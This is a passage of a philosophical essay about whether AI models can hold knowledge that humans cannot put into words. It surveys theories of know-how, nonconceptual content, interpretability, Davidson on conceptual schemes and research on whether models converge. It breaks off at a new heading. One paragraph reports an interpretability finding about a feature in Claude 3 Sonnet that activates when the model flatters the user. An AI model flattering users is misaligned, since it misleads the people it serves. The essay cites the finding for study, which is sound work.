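Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something supports the objection more directly. Someone who knows that Paris is in France knows a true proposition, which a sentence can state, whereas knowing how to swim is an ability, which the philosopher understood as a complex of dispositions to act. Cook Ding, the butcher in Cheng's essay, has an ability of this kind. If Ryle is right, a reader who understands every word of a perfect butchery manual and still cannot carve an ox need not be missing any truth.

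Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* simplifies their account. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is a way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride, and she knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". The mode of presentation is the way she thinks of the fact. Similarly, a shopper might see in a mirror that somebody's bag is open, and close it only when she realises that the bag is hers. She saw the same open bag all along, but she now thinks of it in a way that leads her to act.

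The obvious objection is that someone who can't swim can know that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. *Practical modes of presentation* (Glick, 2015) argues that the practical condition does not adequately solve this problem. *Against intellectualism* (Noë, 2005) goes further and says that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) recounts how the debate has continued, with new theories on both sides.

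Neither view implies that skilled people hold truths that nobody can state. On Ryle's view, an ability is not a truth. On Stanley and Williamson's view, a skilled person does know a truth, but an onlooker can state it by pointing at Hannah and saying, "That is a way for her to ride." The onlooker may not grasp it in the practical way she does. But Hofweber sets aside differences in content that depend only on who is thinking, when and where, and one could also set aside differences that depend only on practical ways of thinking.

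Ryle's distinction is easier to apply to networks, because it does not require them to grasp propositions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters the user. He thinks the feature looks more like a disposition than a concept, since one can flatter people without having a concept of flattery. If so, people can describe what the feature does, but the feature itself cannot be true or false.

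### Below the level of words

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) proposed neural networks as models of human intuition. When beginners follow rules they have been taught, they use concepts they are aware of, and ordinary sentences can describe what they are doing. Smolensky suggested that skilled activities, such as speaking fluently or playing a game by intuition, work differently. In his account, each familiar concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units of a network, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

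A complete, formal and precise description would then generally be workable only in terms of the units and the equations that govern them. Any description in familiar concepts would be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

Smolensky's example was a network that turned English verbs into their past tense. People describe this task using words such as "go" and "went", but the network represented each word by many finer features of its sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

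These features lie below the concepts that most speakers use, but a linguist can name them in English, and the equations are statements too. Smolensky compared the two levels of description to quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics uses more familiar concepts but is only approximately right about atoms, and physicists can state quantum mechanics as well. His argument therefore supports the view that an exact account needs an unfamiliar vocabulary, but not the view that it can't be stated.

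The modular addition network fits this view, since the five circles explain most of how it scores its answers but only the parameters give the scores exactly. Smolensky's argument does not settle how to interpret the units in the middle of a network. Researchers borrowed the sound features in the verb network from existing theories, so they knew what each one meant. Training sets the middle units without such definitions, and an equation for how they interact does not explain what they represent. Smolensky said his aim was to formulate a hypothesis, not to argue for its scientific merits.

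### More shades than names

Perception is a harder case for the objection, because people can see something accurately or inaccurately even when they lack the words for it. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans asked whether people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. If they do not, a person can see a shade without having a concept of it.

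Christopher Peacocke developed this idea in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He argued that perception represents, among other things, how the space around the perceiver is filled, with surfaces at particular distances and in particular directions. This represented layout is not made of concepts, but it can still match the real scene or fail to. So, contrary to the objection, something can lack the structure of a sentence and still be right or wrong, which a skill cannot be.

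John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that people do have concepts for all the shades they see, because they can look at a sample and think "that shade". He required this ability to last at least a little longer than the experience itself, because otherwise "that shade" would not express a concept the person could use in further thought.

Diana Raffman objected that people don't seem to remember exact shades of colour well enough to have lasting concepts of them. They can see that two very similar samples differ when the samples are side by side, but if they see one alone a moment later, they often can't tell which it is. In *Language, Music, and Mind* (1993), she made a similar argument about slight differences in musical pitch, which listeners can hear but cannot remember well enough to name.

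Raffman's objection does not apply to networks. A digital photograph usually records each shade as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. That allows about 16.8 million shades, and anyone can write down the numbers for the one a network received. Researchers can also save the resulting activation vector, so "that vector" passes McDowell's test. But the phrase conveys very little, like "Bob", Hofweber's name for an entire truth.

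Philosophers call a state's content nonconceptual if one can be in the state without having the concepts needed to specify that content. *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026) draws this definition from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. The definition concerns only whoever is in the state, so an observer may have the missing concepts. A network that predicts sex from retinal photographs needs no concept of a blood vessel, but researchers who have that concept can say that men's vessels have more junctions. Even if all of a network's content were nonconceptual, people might still be able to state it.

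### Reading propositions off a network

Chalmers thinks researchers should try to find out what a model represents as true and what its goals are. He calls this propositional interpretability, since it deals with propositional attitudes. These are relations to something true or false, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or supposing that it is hot in order to see what would follow.

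Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that records a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that a particular queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not distinguish a model that represents "kill humans" from one that represents "don't kill humans", because "kill" and "humans" could be active in both. A list of whole propositions would not show whether a model believes that a war has started or wants one to start.

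Some experiments already come close to this for single propositions. Chalmers describes a network that researchers trained to play the board game Othello. They could tell from its activation vectors whether a given square, such as e4, held a black piece. When they changed the vector to the pattern for a white piece on e4, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The category objection therefore fails for this state, because "There is a black piece on e4" is true or false, and the network used the state as a record of which it was.

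Researchers can sometimes read out relations as well. In one study that Chalmers discusses, they identified names such as Greg and countries such as Italy in a model's activation vectors, then used a further test to work out who lived where. This produced propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

These methods work best when researchers know in advance which propositions to look for. The methods can also find something narrower than researchers expected. Researchers edited one model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed some of the model's responses without giving it a fully general belief about the tower. Sparse autoencoders can reveal unexpected concepts, but Chalmers thinks they are less suited to finding how those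 concepts combine into propositions.

Chalmers allows for representations that don't resemble sentences. A mouse may have something like a map of its surroundings, and he counts this as a generalised propositional attitude because it represents the world in a way that can be true or false. People might specify the map's content as a spatial layout, or as the set of all the ways the world could be that fit the map. They could do the same for a network's internal states without settling whether the network has a mind.

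He also allows that a system might represent propositions our language cannot express. A log of its thoughts would then need new notation and might still capture them imperfectly. So his programme gives reason to think that many of a model's states have the kind of content people could try to state, but it does not guarantee they would succeed.

### Concepts as vectors

The objection is also weaker if human concepts are themselves vectors. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argue that they are vectors in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. The philosopher Paul Churchland had long defended a related view. One piece of evidence is that people agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, which would make sense if "robin" lay closer to "bird" in such a space.

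On this view, a vector gets its meaning from its role in a larger computation. Piantadosi and colleagues illustrate this with the way a computer can store a fraction as a pair of numbers. One half becomes (1, 2), one third becomes (1, 3), and the rule for adding them gives

(1 × 3 + 1 × 2, 2 × 3) = (5, 6)

which stands for five sixths. Nothing about the first number in a pair makes it the top of a fraction, except how the rules use it.

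Vectors can also represent whole statements. Let "dog" be (3, 4) and "man" be (4, 3). Adding them gives (7, 7) for both "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog". If the first two places are for whoever bites and the last two for whoever gets bitten, the statements become (3, 4, 4, 3) and (4, 3, 3, 4). More general versions of this method can encode logic and complete programming languages. Piantadosi and colleagues therefore see vectors as a way to unify earlier theories of concepts, including those based on symbols.

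If they are right that every concept is a vector, people already turn vectors into sentences whenever they speak, so the format alone cannot make a model's knowledge inexpressible. But not every vector is a concept. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested the internal states of several networks against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts. The states met several criteria but failed those about causation.

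Vectors may also not be the best way to describe human concepts. Piantadosi and colleagues do not claim that any existing model describes these concepts correctly. Otsuka compares vector spaces with three other mathematical approaches, which treat concepts as hierarchies of categories, as curved surfaces, or as whatever stays the same when other things change. He takes no position on which fits human thought.

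### Testing for what language leaves out

If a language model knew something that nobody could put into words, researchers would struggle to test for it. Trott points out that a test for a text-only model has to consist of text, so researchers must first describe the ability they want to test. Even if they can describe it, a model might learn to give the right answers from text alone. In the extreme case, it could look them up in an enormous table, like the machine in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. A perfect score would therefore not show that the model had the ability.

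Trott's argument applies when the ability cannot be described. A test can still show that a network relies on something nobody has described, because only the question and the answer have to be in words. For example, "Is this a man's eye or a woman's?" is an ordinary question, although nobody can fully explain how the best network answers it. Researchers can also examine activation vectors instead of relying on a model's answers.

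These tests cannot show that the undescribed part is a truth and not just a skill. To show that, researchers would have to find out what would make the network's internal state right or wrong, as they did with the Othello board, and this would already give them at least part of a description.

The objection probably succeeds for some of what a model has learned, such as a disposition to flatter, and fails for states that record how things are. If it succeeded for everything, a model could still hold more than people can say, but only in the harmless way that a cyclist does. She can ride without being able to explain how, and no explanation would give a beginner her sense of balance. That doesn't mean there are facts about bicycles that people cannot state.

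## Do models divide up the world differently from people, and could we tell?

Some of a model's internal states can be true or false, but the model could still sort the world into kinds that have no counterpart in any human language. Fazi makes a similar claim about deep neural networks, which have many layers. She calls their abstractions incommensurable with human ones, meaning that people have no common standard for comparing the two.

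Fazi's example is a program that recognises handwritten zeros. A person might notice that a zero looks like an upright oval. The program learns from thousands of scans, each a grid of numbers for lighter and darker pixels, and picks out patterns that nobody told it to look for. Fazi says that people would not and could not have formed these representations. She argues that explaining an abstraction requires shared experience, and that people share none with a computer. Researchers who look inside the program may therefore find nothing they could translate.

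The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics, where it describes lengths, such as the side and diagonal of a square, that are not whole-number multiples of any common unit. The two are still comparable, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. In 1962, the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend independently applied the word to successive scientific theories. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, explained burning by the release of a substance they called phlogiston, and modern chemistry has no equivalent term. But a historian can learn how those chemists used the word and explain it in modern English. Kuhn therefore distinguished interpreting a term from translating it, which requires an equivalent. Fazi adopts this distinction and says that comparing human and machine abstractions is difficult but possible.

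Fazi is probably right about many of a network's abstractions if incommensurability only means that they have no ready equivalent in human terms. The five circles in the modular addition network had none until researchers worked out what they did and explained them. Those circles are a counterexample to the stronger claim that no explanation could succeed, because the researchers shared no experience with that network. Fazi writes that adequate human representations are missing "at present", which fits the weaker claim better.

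### Could a scheme of concepts be wholly untranslatable?

The philosopher Donald Davidson made the best-known argument against wholly alien concepts in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He starts by tying concepts to language. Speakers of two languages may share a conceptual scheme if each language can be translated into the other, so people with different schemes must speak languages that can't be translated into each other. Davidson first asks whether translation could fail completely.

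A quick answer is that we have no evidence that something is a language unless we can translate it. Davidson thinks this is true, but he wants to argue for it rather than make translatability part of the definition of language. So he looks for another way to recognise a language that would work even if we could not translate a word of it.

Some philosophers had suggested that a language organises the world or our experience. Davidson replies that one can only organise something that has parts. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled by a request to organise the closet itself and leave the shoes and shirts alone. A language that organises the world must therefore pick out things in it. Experience also has parts, such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, and we have to pick these out in familiar ways, so a language that organised experience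 would be very like ours.

Others had suggested that a language, or a theory stated in it, is something that fits experience. Davidson points out that a theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply true. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable. To make sense of that, we would have to understand truth separately from translation, and he thinks we cannot. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to produce a statement like this for each of its sentences:

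"La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white.

In the statement "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white," the second half translates the French sentence into English. Nobody could complete such a statement without a translation, so Davidson concludes that the idea of a true but wholly untranslatable language has no clear content.

Davidson also imagines that Saturnian can be translated into English, and Plutonian into Saturnian but not into English. Our only evidence that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian would be that they told us so, and we might have misunderstood them. We would have the same doubt about a language model that claimed to grasp another model's concept but could not explain it in English.

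Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* summarises Davidson's conclusion as the claim that no one could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. Put this way, the conclusion is open to an objection in Georgetown University's *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, that Davidson confuses whether we have reason to believe that a community speaks a language with whether it does. Others might have radically different concepts even if nobody could ever judge that they did.

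The objection is particularly relevant to neural networks because researchers can record and change a network's activation vectors and observe the effects, without having to rely on its verbal output. Davidson's argument applies most directly to speakers who hold sentences true. Applied to a network that only classifies images, it would suggest that the network has no conceptual scheme at all, not that it shares ours.

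### Are a model's mistakes about our world?

Language models do produce sentences, and Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson's argument against a later article by Fazi (2024). Fazi argues that a language model has no senses and does not refer to the world, but builds a world of its own from the relations between words. On her account, it can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but it cannot connect either word with memories of childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

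Denson replies that people can recognise a model's mistakes only because they take most of what it writes to be about familiar things. If a model cites a book that does not exist, readers call the citation false because they understand it as a claim about real books. Denson accepts that the model may believe nothing, but he thinks its sentences are connected to the world through the people who wrote the text it learned from. He also sees no failure of translation between a model's vectors and its sentences, because he thinks the vectors, like the electrical activity of a brain, are not a language that anyone could translate.

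Fazi argues in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that a language model builds "a representational world within". She holds that an invented citation is an error only for its readers, because the model produces it the same way as a correct one, by finding a likely continuation. People and models exchange tokens but not necessarily meanings. She proposes one world for machines, one for humans and one that they share. Similarly, visitors from another planet would approach us from their own world even while both sides tried to build a common one.

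She also denies that incommensurability makes reality relative to a scheme. Kuhn came to describe incommensurability as local, affecting groups of related terms rather than whole languages, and Feyerabend thought people could overcome translation difficulties through practice. She thinks Davidson was wrong to treat interpretation as a kind of translation.

Fazi is right that a model generates true and false sentences by the same procedure, but its internal states can still be right or wrong about something outside the model, not just consistent or inconsistent with one another. If the Othello network represented a black piece on a square that held a white one, that state was wrong, however well it fitted the network's other states. This supports Denson's view that models and people can represent the same things. But the researchers tested for squares and pieces, which they already had words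 for, so the result does not rule out other states that match none of our descriptions.

Once Fazi accepts a shared world and local incommensurability, her disagreement with Davidson is about partial failures of translation, not the wholly untranslatable conceptual scheme he attacked.

### When translation fails only in places

Davidson discusses partial failure using two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl. Both have two masts, but the rear mast is in a different place. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl". Your friend may have misidentified the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If the light is good and the boat is close, the second explanation is more likely. You can weigh these possibilities only because you both agree about almost everything else, including that there is a boat.

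Davidson concludes that to interpret anyone at all, we have to assume that most of what they hold true is true, a principle he calls charity. This means that no evidence can force us to say that a disagreement is about concepts and not about beliefs. The games played by the chess program AlphaZero, for example, would be the same whether we say that it has a concept of a strong position that grandmasters lack, or that it has the same concept and more accurate beliefs about which positions are strong.

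Davidson's argument does not rule out partial failure of translation. He says that one language may contain simple terms that match no term in another, and that we can identify a breakdown when it is local enough. He denies only that such breakdowns give a clear meaning to the idea of a different conceptual scheme. His argument is therefore compatible with a model that tracks many properties that English has no word for, as long as we can interpret enough of the rest, though he does not say how much is enough.

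Davidson does not show that we could fill every gap. So even if he is right about wholly alien schemes, Hofweber's question about truths that no human could express remains open.

### Comparing spaces that have no common axes

Davidson remarked that different points of view make sense only if people can plot them on a common coordinate system. Philosophers who wanted to compare neural networks needed such a system in a more literal sense.

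In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed state-space semantics, in which a concept's meaning is its position in a network's activation space, and concepts that lie close together have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that this gives no way to compare concepts in two different networks. If one network has 40 units in a layer and another has 60, a list of 40 numbers does not identify a point in the larger space. Even if both had 40 units, the first axis might track size in one network and colour in the other. To match the axes, we would need to know what each axis means, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

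Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) by comparing distances between points instead of the points' coordinates. Suppose that one network uses two dimensions and another uses three:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Cat | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Jellyfish | (3, 4) | (1, 5, 4) |

If the distance from dog to cat is 3 in each of two networks, from cat to jellyfish 4 and from dog to jellyfish 5, the two arrangements have the same shape, even if the networks have no axes in common. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks of different sizes to classify colours, varied how they encoded the colours as input, and found that the networks ended up with similar patterns of distances.

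This answers the objection about axes but doesn't fully resolve the worry about meaning. If three concepts are all the same distance apart in each of two networks, there are six ways to match them, and the distances don't show which is right. Laakso and Cottrell avoided this problem by giving both networks the same colours, so they already knew which points to pair. Such comparisons show whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way, but this doesn't establish that their representations have the same meaning.

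### Do better models become more alike?

Researchers have since applied the same idea to much larger networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as models improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should represent that world in the same way.

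To compare two models, they find each input's k nearest neighbours in each model, then calculate

alignment = average over all inputs of (number of neighbours in common ÷ k)

If k is 3, and the nearest neighbours of "dog" are "wolf", "fox" and "cat" in one model and "wolf", "fox" and "horse" in the other, "dog" scores two thirds.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training task. Models that performed well on a range of tasks had more similar representations than those that performed badly. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. Language models more closely aligned with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common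 sense and mathematics.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that different models' representations converge partly because a model that has to perform many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. A larger model is also more likely to reach the best one. But the paper acknowledges that different senses can carry different information. Touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour, for example, so a model trained on touch may never represent objects in quite the same way as one trained on pictures.

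Agreement scores between vision and language models reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours per input, this means that the models share fewer than two on average. That is still well above chance, since two unrelated models would score about 0.01 with 1,000 inputs. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

### How much of the agreement is real?

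Other scores compare all the distances or similarities instead of only the nearest neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a model's size can inflate these scores.

One problem is width, the number of dimensions in each vector. A widely used score called CKA, or centred kernel alignment, should be close to 0 for two unrelated sets of vectors. For random vectors with independent entries, its chance level is actually about

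number of dimensions ÷ (number of dimensions + number of inputs)

With 1,000 inputs, the similarity score expected by chance is 0.09 for vectors with 100 dimensions but 0.5 for vectors with 1,000. The effect is usually smaller in real activation vectors because their entries are not independent, but wider models can still look more alike than they are. The chance level for shared neighbours does not depend on width.

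Researchers also often do not know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest similarity score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the data. To compare a vision model with a language model, they repeatedly match pictures with the wrong captions and record the scores. If they are reporting the highest score across layers, they also take the highest score from each shuffled comparison. They then choose a threshold that the shuffled scores rarely exceed. An observed score below the threshold becomes 0, and any other score becomes

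(observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

An observed score of 0.55 looks substantial, but if the threshold is 0.52, the corrected score is only about 0.06.

After this correction, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement largely disappeared. The same inputs were still close neighbours in different models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

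*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this conclusion, showing that calibrating the highest score across layers can remove the evidence of overall convergence. Suppose that one pair of layers scores 0.4 with real data and 0.1 with shuffled data, while another pair scores 0.5 with both. The highest score is 0.5 in both cases, so the correction gives 0 and hides the real similarity between the layers that scored 0.4. *From Plato to Aristotle* concludes that overall convergence remains an open question. It also points out that shared neighbours are a weak form of agreement, so Huh and colleagues' evidence never fully supported their much stronger claim.

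*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the scores differ in more than scale. Some compare which inputs are neighbours, and others compare the distances between inputs. The results may therefore show that models match on which inputs are neighbours but not on exact distances, and the difference between small and large scales may matter less.

Some similarity between models may have nothing to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity of 0.612 on the CKA measure. Untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864, and their similarity must have come from their design and the inputs. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and the statistics of language, and argues that it is not evidence of a common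 model of reality.

The comparison is a good reason to distrust a high similarity score on its own, but it does not show that the similarity between trained models is equally uninformative. Two good maps of the same city agree less than two blank maps do, but their agreement is more informative. To judge whether similarity between models is informative, researchers need to know what the shared structure lets a model do. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that models were most alike while processing the input, before they reached a decision, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. The paper suggests that models process language in a similar way but differ in how they reason from it.

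### Does agreement show what a representation is about?

Even if models do converge, it is unclear what they converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea that vectors for different kinds of data have a common structure, but finds the Platonic version of this idea, from Huh and colleagues, unclear. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events. The paper argues that representations could not converge on this distribution, because it is not itself a representation. They might converge on a model's knowledge of the distribution, but Huh and colleagues do not explain what such knowledge would consist of.

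*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state is active for horses and for cows on dark nights. It might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "a horse or a cow on a dark night" and always be right. If two models both have this state, with the same neighbours, comparing them does not show which interpretation is correct. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis would have to account for how models use representations in tasks, which the Othello experiments already examined.

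This problem also limits the use of similarity scores in the dispute between Fazi and Denson. A high score would count against the idea that every model arranges things in a private way. But it would not show that the models refer to our world, since systems that learned the same patterns in text could arrange words in the same way without referring to anything.

### Translating without a dictionary

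The comparisons so far require knowing which vector in one model corresponds to which in another. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and aimed to convert one model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

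They trained a network to convert vectors from each model into a common form and then into the other model's form. Another network tried to distinguish the converted vectors from real ones, and the converter learned to fool it. But a converter could produce realistic vectors for the wrong texts, so they also required that a vector converted to the other model's form and back return to where it started, and that vectors that were similar before conversion remain similar afterwards.

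The converted vectors had a similarity of up to 0.92 with the vectors that the second model produced for the same texts. The method also matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without a mistake. It worked between models with different designs, sizes and training data.

This result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of scoring than a high CKA, because the method finds the correct counterpart for individual texts. It also weakens Fodor and Lepore's objection in practice, because nobody had to say what any axis meant. The arrangement of the vectors was irregular enough to rule out nearly all the wrong matches. But the models all learned from text that people wrote, much of it from similar sources. The experiment shows that two such models can have closely related arrangements, but it doesn't show that a model trained on something entirely different would share them.

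### Comparing models with people

In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models sort objects as people do. They used a reverse-dictionary task, giving the language model LLaMA3-70B a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asking for the word. They took the vector just before the answer as the model's representation of the concept. The model gave the expected word 79.5 per cent of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5 per cent with 24.

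The prompts also included a misleading example, which paired the description in question with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. With more correct examples of other concepts, it gave the proper word more often, which suggests it was doing more than looking up the description in the prompt.

The arrangement of concepts also became more stable as the prompt included more examples. Xu and colleagues compared the arrangements with the one produced by 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. So a model's arrangement of concepts depends on the prompt, but it changes little once the prompt makes the task clear. Among 67 language models, those that did better on the task tended to have arrangements closer to LLaMA3-70B's.

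The researchers then compared the vectors with three kinds of human judgment. People had rated how similar pairs of words were, chosen the odd one out from pictures of three objects, and assigned categories such as animals and food. The researchers also tested older word vectors, built from counts of which words appear near one another.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | Older word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings (rank correlation with people) | 0.776 | 0.464 |
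| Odd one out (agreement with people) | 63.2% | 48.1% |
| Categories (accuracy) | 92.3% | 77.9% |

Random guessing would identify the odd one out a third of the time. Because people don't always agree with one another, Xu and colleagues estimate that even a perfect model of their judgments would be right only 67.7 per cent of the time. LLaMA3-70B therefore achieved about 87 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing, using text alone, although the people had judged pictures.

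This is strong evidence against the idea that language models divide up everyday objects in a wholly alien way. Fazi's thesis is about the abstractions a network uses, and here people's judgments of similarity provide a common standard for comparing some of those abstractions with human ones. She could reply that the vectors predict these judgments without representing objects as people do, but that would be a narrower claim than that no common standard exists.

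### What a high score can hide

Models and people may agree because models learn from data that people produced. People write that cats and dogs are pets, so a model that learns to predict their sentences will probably place cats and dogs close together. Vision models learn from images that people chose to photograph and often labelled. If this explains the agreement, it does not show that everyone would have to divide the world in this way.

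AlphaZero learned chess without human games and still shares many concepts with human players, so agreement does not always come from imitation. But AlphaZero and people play by the same rules, which may leave few good ways to think about the game. Everyday life has no such rules or single measure of success.

A high average can also hide local differences. In Xu and colleagues' odd-one-out test, a model that predicted human choices as well as possible for 87 per cent of the sets, and chose at random for the other 13 per cent, would also score 63.2 per cent. The sets on which it chose at random could all involve the same few kinds of object.

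Comparing distances makes small differences even harder to notice. If a model arranged ten out of 1,000 concepts in a completely alien way and the rest exactly as people do, only about 2 per cent of the 499,500 pairs of concepts would be affected. The correlation between the model's distances and people's could still be about 0.98. Model metamers that people can't recognise, but that a network treats like ordinary images, also show that a model can agree with people on ordinary pictures but not on unusual ones.

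Xu and colleagues' test was also limited by its choice of concepts. They began with words and descriptions that people already had, so the test could not include a concept without a name. Jha and colleagues could translate between models without naming anything, but a successful translation would not reveal whether both models had a concept that people lacked.

Researchers can look for these differences by examining each concept's neighbours separately instead of averaging over all concepts. They could also use familiar concepts as landmarks for an unfamiliar one. In a space with 7,168 dimensions, the distances to 7,169 suitably placed landmarks fix the position of any other point. If a model had a concept with no name, researchers could therefore state exactly where it lies in relation to concepts people already understand.

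If Churchland is right that a concept's meaning is its position, those distances would specify its meaning, although nobody could take them all in at once. If position alone doesn't determine meaning, researchers would still have to find out what the concept is about and how the model uses it. Schut and her co-authors faced this problem when they tried to define one of AlphaZero's concepts by its relations to familiar ones.

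## Could there be truths that no human could express?

Even a concept that nobody has named could have a position among concepts people already understand. The strongest claim is that a model holds truths people could not say or think even with such a guide and unlimited time and memory. Nobody can give an example of such a truth, so anyone who believes in them has to rely on general arguments. Hofweber sets out four and thinks most philosophers hold views that should lead them to accept that such truths exist, though he rejects that conclusion himself.

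### Four arguments for inexpressible truths

Human minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects that people needed to eat or avoid. Very small things behave differently, and other parts of reality may be even stranger. Hofweber argues that a mind adapted to such a narrow range of problems is unlikely to be able to represent everything. But people can think about electrons, although their ancestors never needed to, so the problems a mind evolved to solve don't determine what it can represent.

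Training an artificial network to predict text or win at chess doesn't prepare it to represent all of reality either. We should expect its limits to differ from ours, but that is as much a reason to think it misses things we can grasp as to think it represents things we can't.

Hofweber's second argument is an analogy. A honeybee can represent where nectar is, but it can't represent that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Aliens or gods might stand to us as we stand to the bee, and they could list facts that we can't represent. They need not exist for the argument to work, because the facts would exist anyway. *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (Hofweber 2016) makes the same point with a squirrel, and ranks all creatures, actual or possible, by what they can represent. People may rank above every other creature that exists, but it would take luck for them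 to be at the top.

A bee may not have thoughts. Its internal states might only carry information, as tree rings do about a tree's age. Hofweber replies that the aliens could still have thoughts that we can't have. But if bees have no thoughts, we can learn little about how two thinking creatures might differ by comparing bees with people.

Thomas Nagel's earlier version, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), avoids this problem. He imagined people whose mental age never passes nine. They can talk and reason, but they will never understand some things that we do. Other beings might be as far above us as we are above them. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* describes the view Nagel opposes as the claim that if something exists, someone with a mind roughly like ours could conceive that it exists. Nagel calls this a form of idealism because it ties reality to what minds like ours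 can conceive. His opponents could reply that the people in his example may just have too little memory and concentration. The truths they miss would then be de facto ineffable for them, and the example would not show that any truth is ineffable in principle.

The third argument compares the number of facts with the number of sentences. A language has a finite vocabulary and every sentence has a finite length, so we could put all possible sentences in one numbered list, starting with the shortest. But no numbered list can contain all the real numbers, which include every endless decimal. Suppose a list begins with 0.500…, 0.333… and 0.141…. Changing the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second and the third digit of the third gives 0.642…. If we continue in this way, and avoid 0s and 9s, the result differs from every number on the list. For each real number, there is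 the fact that it is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences.

People can use the same sentence to state different facts, for example by pointing at different things and saying, "I'll have another one of those." Hofweber doubts that pointing helps much with real numbers. But the truths this argument uncovers are not very mysterious, because everyone understands the form "x is a real number" and lacks only a name for x, which an alien could give us.

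The counting argument doesn't support the idea that a network holds inexpressible truths, because a network has finitely many possible states and English has infinitely many sentences. A computer stores only finitely many digits, so one of Kimi K3's 114,688-bit activation vectors can be in at most 2 to the power of 114,688 states, a number with about 34,500 digits. The network as a whole is also finite, since it has finitely many parameters and accepts texts of limited length. There are therefore enough English sentences to pair each state with a different one, although this doesn't guarantee that any of them has the right meaning.

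Hofweber's last argument is that if people can represent every fact, then what is true matches exactly what people can represent, and this match would need an explanation because the two seem very different. Reality shapes our minds, but that explains only why we are often right, not why we could represent every fact. The match would be easier to explain if our minds shaped reality, but electrons existed long before people did. Without another explanation, Hofweber says, we should expect that there are some facts people cannot represent.

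A language model learns from text that people wrote, so much of what it represents should be expressible in human language. This explains at least some of the match. A network trained on retinal photographs or neutrino data did not learn from sentences, so its representations have more room to differ. The argument does not show that any particular state of either kind of network is inexpressible.

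### Are some problems closed to human minds?

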